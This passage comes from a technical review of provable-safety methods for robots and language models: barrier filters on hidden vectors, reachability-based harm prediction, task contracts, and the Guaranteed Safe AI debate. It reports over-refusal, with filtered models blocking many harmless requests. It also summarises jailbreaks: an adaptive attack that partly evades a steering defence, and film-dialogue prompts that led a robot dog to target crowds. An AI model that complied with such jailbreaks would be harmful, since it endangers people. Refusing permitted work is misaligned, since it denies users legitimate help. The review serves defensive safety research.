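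In a shopping task, the agent had to bring a cart below a $50 budget by removing at most five items before checkout, so doing nothing would have broken the budget. The trained filter succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. Neither result comes with a proof, because both the danger estimate and the recovery policy are learned. To extend the tool-call certificate to such tasks, an engineer would have to replace HALT with a recovery procedure and bound that procedure's risk.

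### Barriers on a language model's hidden vectors

The safe set is the hardest part of a safety filter to find a substitute for in a conversation. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, use a second model to check replies in settings such as autism therapy at home. They treat the conversation as a system whose path must stay within limits, but say they can't give an absolute formal guarantee. The conversation's state is uncertain, and a norm such as "don't escalate conflict" is hard to turn into a test.

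BarrierSteer learns the safe set from examples instead. It works as follows.

1. Tran and colleagues collect a language model's hidden vectors at layer 20 while it produces safe and harmful responses. Every vector from a harmful response counts as unsafe, even if it comes from a harmless opening sentence.
2. They train neural networks to give safe vectors a score b ≥ 0 and unsafe ones a negative score. The log-sum-exp formula merges several scores into one.
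3. At each new token, the software measures how the vector z has moved since the previous token. If this movement u breaks the condition ∇b(z)·u ≥ −αb(z), the software changes it as little as possible to satisfy the condition.
4. The model continues from the corrected vector.

With one merged score, the correction has the same closed form as the projection filter and takes 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token, compared with 191 milliseconds for an earlier method that searches for a correction by gradient descent.

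The first two columns of results show how often attacks produced harmful text, averaged over nine types of attack. Tran and colleagues also used prompts from these attacks to get training data, but they tested with harmful requests that weren't in the training set. The next two columns show results for an adaptive attack, which optimises its prompts against the defended model and wasn't used in training.

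| Model | Nine attacks, before | Nine attacks, after | Adaptive attack, before | Adaptive attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70% | 53.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 19.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 24.8% |

BarrierSteer nearly eliminated the familiar attacks, but the adaptive attack still succeeded about half the time on Gemma. The method rarely made models much more likely to refuse harmless requests. Tran and colleagues' claim that it preserves performance on other tasks is mostly true, but Qwen2-1.5B's score on a mathematics test fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. Three other steering methods produced similar drops, so the barrier itself may not be the cause. With stronger steering (α = 1 instead of 0.01), Qwen2-1.5B resisted all nine attacks but refused 77% of harmless test prompts.

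According to the theorem, the corrected movement satisfies the barrier condition, so the learned safe set is locally invariant under the assumed dynamics, ż = u. These dynamics are almost as simple as the wall robot's. They describe the correction but not how the transformer computes the next vector, and they treat motion as continuous, although each token is a full step.

Even a perfect invariance proof wouldn't show that the text is harmless. If the learned score were 1 for every vector, the barrier condition would always hold, the learned safe set would be invariant, and BarrierSteer would never change anything. A real score is more informative, but if it is positive for the vectors behind some harmful answer, the theorem doesn't rule out that answer. Only tests on text can show how well the boundary separates harmful responses from harmless ones. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their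 method gives no strict worst-case guarantee for generated text.

### Predicting harmful text with reachability

BRT-Align tries to detect that a response will become harmful before any harmful words appear. Karnik and Bansal use an existing classifier, trained on about 58 million tweets, to estimate the probability c that text is offensive. They define the margin as 0.5 − c, so text counts as a failure when c is at least 0.5. A neural network learns to predict, from the current hidden vector, the lowest margin the response will reach if the model always outputs its most likely next token. If the predicted margin is too low, the filter samples small changes to the vector and keeps the one with the highest predicted margin.

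In reachability analysis for robots, the state determines what can happen next. Here the state is only the hidden vector for the latest token, not the model's full record of the conversation, so two conversations with similar vectors could continue differently. The prediction is also learned from sampled responses, whereas the grid calculation for the taxiing aircraft covered every error within its limits. If the model samples its next token at random, as deployed models often do, it may not follow the predicted path.

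On Llama2-7B, the version trained with reinforcement learning detected 98.5% of the responses that ended up offensive and passed 75.0% of the others. At these rates, about three in five alarms would be false on a test set where 14% of this model's responses were offensive. Across models, the warning came 7 to 10 tokens in advance on average. Karnik and Bansal also steered responses that would otherwise have been offensive. The share that became inoffensive ranged from 54% on Falcon-7B to 85% on Qwen2-1.5B. Steered responses were usually somewhat less related to the prompt.

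The same classifier defined failure during training and scored the final responses, so these figures don't measure kinds of harm that it doesn't detect. It might count polite instructions for building a weapon as safe and a quoted insult as a failure. Karnik and Bansal list misinformation, encouragement of self-harm and jailbreaks among the harms their experiments leave out.

### Task contracts for robots that follow instructions

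SafeGate uses readable rules instead of a learned boundary. When a user gives a robot a command, such as to bring hot coffee to their daughter, SafeGate processes it in six stages.

1. A language model lists possible hazards in the task, the surroundings and the person served. It also lists missing information, such as the daughter's age.
2. The system matches each hazard to a human-written template and fills in the names of the objects and people.
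3. A fixed set of rules rejects the command, asks for more information or authorises it. For example, the rules reject a command with a severe hazard that no condition can prevent.
4. For an authorised command, the software combines the templates into a *task safety contract*. The contract contains invariants that must always hold, guards that must hold before particular actions, and conditions that require an immediate stop.
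5. A planner writes a sequence of actions. The software works out the symbolic state after each one and uses Z3, an automated logic solver, to check the plan against the contract.
6. A monitor checks the contract again as the robot acts, and halts it after any violation.

Suppose the contract for the coffee requires the cup to have a lid and the daughter to be seated before the robot hands it over. The solver can detect a plan that hands over the cup first. But if the language model doesn't identify the coffee as hot in the first stage, the contract may omit both conditions, and the same plan would then pass. The decision rules and the solver give consistent answers for the hazards they receive, but they can't establish that the list of hazards is complete, that a template prevents its hazard, or that the symbolic scene matches the room. For example, a cup without a lid meets the lid condition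 if the scene description wrongly records it as having one.

Obi and colleagues tested the first three stages on a benchmark of 230 commands they wrote themselves. SafeGate used GPT-4o for the language steps. "Asked about ambiguous commands" is the share of ambiguous commands for which the system requested more information.

| System | Safe commands authorised | Unsafe commands authorised | Asked about ambiguous commands |
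|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o with a safety prompt | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| SELP (rule-based) | 85.5% | 26% | cannot ask |
| RoboGuard (rule-based) | 74.7% | 39% | cannot ask |

SafeGate blocked all 100 unsafe commands, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3% on similar commands. It was much more useful than GPT-4o alone, which did not let almost half the safe commands through. SafeGate was weaker on ambiguous commands. It asked for clarification on fewer than a third of them and authorised some of the others because the language model rated the information as sufficient.

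SafeGate again blocked every hazardous command in a further 30 simulated scenarios, but all 30 were hazardous, so a system that refused everything would have scored the same. Obi and colleagues report only qualitative results from a physical robot for the contracts, the plan checks and the runtime monitor, so the stages that check the plan symbolically have no published failure rate. The measured benefit therefore comes from the stages that interpret language and decide whether to start.

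## Checking the model, the specification and the code behind the proof

A plan that passes SafeGate's solver can still cause harm if its contract omits a condition or the robot moves differently from the symbolic model. A barrier filter can also fail to prevent harm, even when every component meets its contract, because the plant may differ from its model, the specification may leave out a harm, or the running program may differ from the verified mathematics.

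### When the plant differs from its model

The wall robot's proof uses the model ẋ = −u. Suppose its wheels are 10% larger than the software assumes, so the robot moves at 1.1u. If the filter runs continuously and measures x directly, this error is as harmless as the downstream component that added 15% to every command. But if the filter runs every two seconds, the longest interval the model allows, there is no room for error. From x = 5, a command of 2 m/s carries the robot 4.4 m and leaves it 0.6 m from the wall instead of 1 m.

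The same error is also dangerous if the robot estimates its position by counting wheel turns. It starts at 5 m and stops when it has counted 4 m of travel, but it has travelled 4.4 m. It crosses the line after 4.8 seconds.

Delays cause a different kind of error. Suppose each command takes effect one second late, and the robot is at x = 5 with a second's worth of 2 m/s commands already on the way. It crosses the line after 2.7 seconds and comes within 0.84 m of the wall. From the same start, it would not cross if the delay were below about 0.7 seconds. If the engineer knows the delay, the filter can predict where the robot will be when a new command takes effect. Here the robot will be at x = 3, so the filter should allow 1 m/s instead of 2 m/s.

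If the engineer knows only the largest possible errors, the safe set has to allow for them. The robot that brakes at 1 m/s² used h = x − 1 − v²/2. At x = 3 and v = 2, h is zero, and full braking stops the robot exactly on the line. If the brakes respond 0.3 seconds late and are 10% weaker than expected, it stops 0.18 m from the wall. A robust version subtracts the distance covered during the delay and uses the weaker brakes:

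h = x − 1 − 0.3v − v²/1.8.

At 2 m/s, the robot must now start braking at 3.82 m instead of 3 m. This assumes its speed stays constant during the delay. If an earlier command could still accelerate the robot, the margin must also account for that acceleration.

Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) point out in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* that such guarantees need a correct disturbance bound. A disturbance bound based on braking tests on dry, wet and dusty floors won't cover an oil spill.

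### Monitoring the model while the robot runs

A run-time monitor can detect some of these errors by comparing the robot's motion with the model's prediction. Suppose the proof allows a 10% speed error and a laser measures distance to within 1 cm, so the difference between two readings can be wrong by up to 2 cm. After one second at 2 m/s, the monitor should raise an alarm if the measured distance travelled differs from the prediction by more than 22 cm, which is the permitted 20 cm plus the measurement error. The monitor is then certain to detect a speed error above 12%. At 0.2 m/s, the same measurement error is a larger share of the distance travelled, so the monitor is certain to detect only speed errors above 30%.

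By the time the alarm sounds, the robot may already be closer to the wall than the model predicted. The safety margin must cover this difference plus the distance the robot travels before the backup takes effect. The backup also has to work despite the fault that triggered the alarm, so full braking is a poor backup when the brakes have failed.

The review *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) describes a shift in verification research from offline proofs to modular assurance at run time. When nobody can prove how accurate a model is, a monitor is useful because it limits how long the system relies on a wrong model. It does this only for errors that the sensors can detect, and it doesn't provide a bound on the model's error.

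### When the specification leaves out a harm

A robot can satisfy its specification and still hurt someone. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues argue in *Beyond alignment* (*Science Robotics*, 2026) that robots controlled by AI models need layered safeguards that take context into account. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), George Pappas, the senior author of *Beyond alignment*, gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine into a mug but not onto someone's hand.

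The arm's joints may move identically in both cases. If the state contains only joint positions and speeds, every function h has the same value for both, so no barrier function can allow one and forbid the other. The engineer has to add the water temperature and the positions of the hand and the mug to the state.

Reviewers can therefore look for pairs of situations that have the same state in the model but would be judged differently by people. One such pair proves that the state lacks a variable. For the wall robot, x = 5 describes both an empty corridor and a corridor with a child at 4 m. Failing to find a pair doesn't prove that the specification is complete, since the reviewers may have overlooked a harm.

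Ravichandran and colleagues, who developed a system called CORE, measured how much a specification based only on obstacles can miss. They created tasks in which the robot could avoid every collision but still go somewhere it shouldn't, such as past a line of traffic cones or too close to a forklift.

1. A vision-language model looks at the camera image and writes rules such as "around the wet-floor sign is unsafe".
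2. A segmentation model finds the named objects, and software marks the safe and unsafe areas on a map.
3. The barrier function h is the distance to the edge of the safe area, and a QP filters the robot's commands.

The experiments compared CORE with a filter that only avoided obstacles, a version with rules written before the robot saw the building, and a version that received the correct rules. The table shows the number of successes in simulation.

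| Filter | Safe tasks allowed | Unsafe tasks prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles only | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Rules written in advance | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| CORE | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Correct rules supplied | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

On a physical Spot robot, the obstacle filter again prevented none of the unsafe tasks, while CORE prevented 13 of 15. Ravichandran and colleagues attributed every failure to a rule that was missing, wrong or misplaced on the map, and none to the filter's enforcement of the rules it received. A more careful proof of the QP would therefore have prevented none of them.

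CORE reduces the specification gap by making the rules depend on perception, which has its own error rate. If the assumed detection rates are correct, its theorem gives a 90% probability that a trajectory stays safe. The team calibrated those rates on 100 images from its own experimental setup. It also set aside a third of the permitted 10% risk for contexts where the model can't recognise the hazard, but the theorem doesn't show that such contexts are that rare in a new building. The 28 successes in 30 unsafe tasks are consistent with the guarantee, but also with a true success rate of about 80%.

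Some harms also depend on what the user wants the robot to do. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes tests in which requests written as film dialogue led a robot dog to identify crowds as places to put an explosive. A collision filter would let the robot carry an explosive to a crowd. Barez, a co-author of the *Science Robotics* article, recommends safety layers that don't depend on the AI being right, such as zones around people that a robot's arm can't enter. These zones would prevent many injuries without any judgement about context, but they would also stop the robot from handing someone a cup. They still need a reliable way to detect people.

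*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of safety: action safety (physical limits), decision safety (whether an action suits its context) and human-centred safety (people's intentions and expectations). Most of the barrier functions in the robot studies above address only action safety. Researchers who prove action safety should therefore name the property they proved, such as "the gripper doesn't touch the marked obstacle", rather than call the whole robot safe.

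### When the code differs from the mathematics

The filter's proof uses exact real numbers, but computers round them. Suppose the wall robot stores its position as metres north of the equator, which is about 5.7 million in London. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers of that size are 0.5 apart. At 2 m/s, the robot moves 0.2 m in each 0.1-second step, but adding 0.2 to the stored position rounds back to the old value, so the stored position never changes. The filter keeps allowing 2 m/s, and the robot hits the wall after 2.5 seconds. Storing the distance to the wall instead would reduce the rounding error to less than a thousandth of a millimetre.

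Optimisers add their own error, because they stop once the answer violates the constraints by less than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.001 m/s, the wall robot could come to rest 2 mm past the line. The tolerance applies to the constraint as coded, so if both sides are multiplied by 0.01, the same tolerance allows a violation of 0.1 m/s, and the robot could end up 0.2 m past the line.

A simple check after the QP can catch this. The program puts the proposed answer back into the original inequality and applies a known safe action if the inequality doesn't hold. It should also subtract a small amount from the limit to cover rounding in the check. This removes the need to verify the optimiser, because the check rejects any answer that violates the inequality.

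The program must also finish each step on time. A short average time per step, like the one reported for AEGIS, doesn't guarantee that the slowest step will be short enough. Capping the optimiser's iterations helps, but the operating system may still pause the program. A separate timer can stop the motors if no new command arrives before a timeout. For the wall robot, the timeout can be up to two seconds, the limit derived earlier.

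A machine-checked proof of the code can rule out software faults that tests miss. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives two precedents: the fully verified microkernel seL4 and HACMS (a US defence research programme that used formal methods to eliminate exploitable bugs). A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that keeps programs separate, so in a robot it could prevent a fault in the transformer's software from overwriting the filter's memory.

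Verified software still depends on its hardware. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson gives the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain software faults in the lander, but this didn't prove that the landing would succeed or that a transistor wouldn't fail. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, and roughly half of all such missions have failed. If those figures applied, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

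### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to extend this approach from individual controllers to AI systems in general. Their proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three components:

1. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
2. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
3. A *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

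For the wall robot, the model is the equation ẋ = −u, the specification is the condition x ≥ 1, and the proof uses the barrier theorem. As with a safety filter, the AI can remain a black box if the verifier can check its outputs.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component separately, which makes it easier to see where a guarantee is weak. The wall robot's grades in the last column are approximate.

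| Component | Lowest level | Highest level | Wall robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world | 3: written and checked by people |
| Specification | 0: none | 7: everything people might want, in every context | 3: one limited property, written by hand |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 10: a sound bound with a proof people can read | 10 |

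The wall robot gets the highest grade for its verifier, but its specification still doesn't mention the child in the corridor.

They argue that this effort is worthwhile because testing can't rule out rare or deliberately hidden failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better theory later reduced the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

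The guarantee can account for the risk that the world model is wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.00001 and ten steps a second, this gives 94% over ten minutes. For the formula to apply, the bound ε must hold at each step whatever happened earlier.

### The dispute over models and specifications

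Dickson argues that nobody can build adequate world models for the most serious AI threats. He says that proofs apply to symbols, and that even self-driving cars, despite enormous investment, rely on approximate models and have no guarantee against crashes. He also argues that proofs about the physical behaviour of machines would be so valuable that we should already see examples if they were practical. He doesn't count bridges as examples because structural engineers calculate estimates and tolerances rather than guarantees.

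Modelling is hardest where people or other living things are involved. One proposed application is a DNA synthesiser that provably never makes anything harmful, which would require a model of what its products do in the human body. The body has about 36 trillion cells, and in 2022 a leading simulation covered a single very simple cell for 20 minutes. A model also needs data about the starting state of what it simulates, and mapping one millionth of a human brain took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. If the harm is misinformation, it isn't clear whose mind the model should include.

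Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, adds that a world model doesn't solve the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend that effort on identifying specific threats and checking the defences against them. He developed a widely used software-testing tool and supports formal methods as one part of AI safety.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be sound without being exact. To prove that a machine won't overheat, it may be enough to know that its temperature stays below 50 degrees. Similarly, the robust brake model gives a correct limit on where the robot will stop, though not the exact point, if the delay and braking strength stay within their bounds. The paper also denies that the proposal requires certainty. A proof can establish that the probability of failure is at most 1%, and a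 monitor can switch to a backup when the model's predictions fail.

For DNA, the reply suggests checking whether any protein made by a virus could help it enter a human cell, instead of simulating a whole body. This check would reject some useful gene therapies, which wouldn't make it unsound, but missing a harm would. Dickson mentions that someone could insert a sequence directly into a cell's DNA, which wouldn't require a viral protein. The narrower model therefore makes a proof more feasible, but the proof covers less. The reply acknowledges that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities.

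Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated harmful plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a verifier has to bound the results of every action it permits. They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that an explicit model at least lets other people inspect them. That is a reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that they are true.

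The two sides disagree more about the general claim than about particular applications. The reply concedes that the approach doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. It recommends electrical grids, supply chains and software, where the science is better understood. A home robot falls between these cases, because engineers can bound its braking distance but no one has a complete specification of what it shouldn't do around a child.

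The approach's main funder has also narrowed its plans. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple launched. ARIA (2025) said it stopped selecting a team to develop the AI capabilities for a general-purpose workflow because it expected many of them to arrive soon without its support. The programme now concentrates on mathematical tools and cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. This fits the critics' view that software is the most promising place to start, but ARIA's stated reason was the speed of AI progress, not a failure to model the physical world.

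### A checklist for claims of provable safety

These questions apply to any paper that claims provable safety. If a paper leaves one unanswered, that part of its claim rests on an unstated assumption.

1. What exact property does the theorem guarantee, and does it hold for every run, with a stated probability, or only on average?
2. Which outputs of the transformer does the proof rely on, and what bounds their errors?
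3. Does any component change the command after the last safety check?
4. How far may the real plant differ from the model, and which measurements support that figure?
5. Does the guarantee hold between control updates at the update rate used in the experiments?
6. What does the system do when the filter finds no safe action, a proposal arrives late or a monitor raises an alarm, and is that response proved safe?
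7. Which foreseeable harms does the specification leave out?
8. Does the proof or a run-time check cover rounding, solver tolerance and the longest computation time?
9. How many safety violations occurred in the experiments, out of how many runs, and which assumption failed in each?
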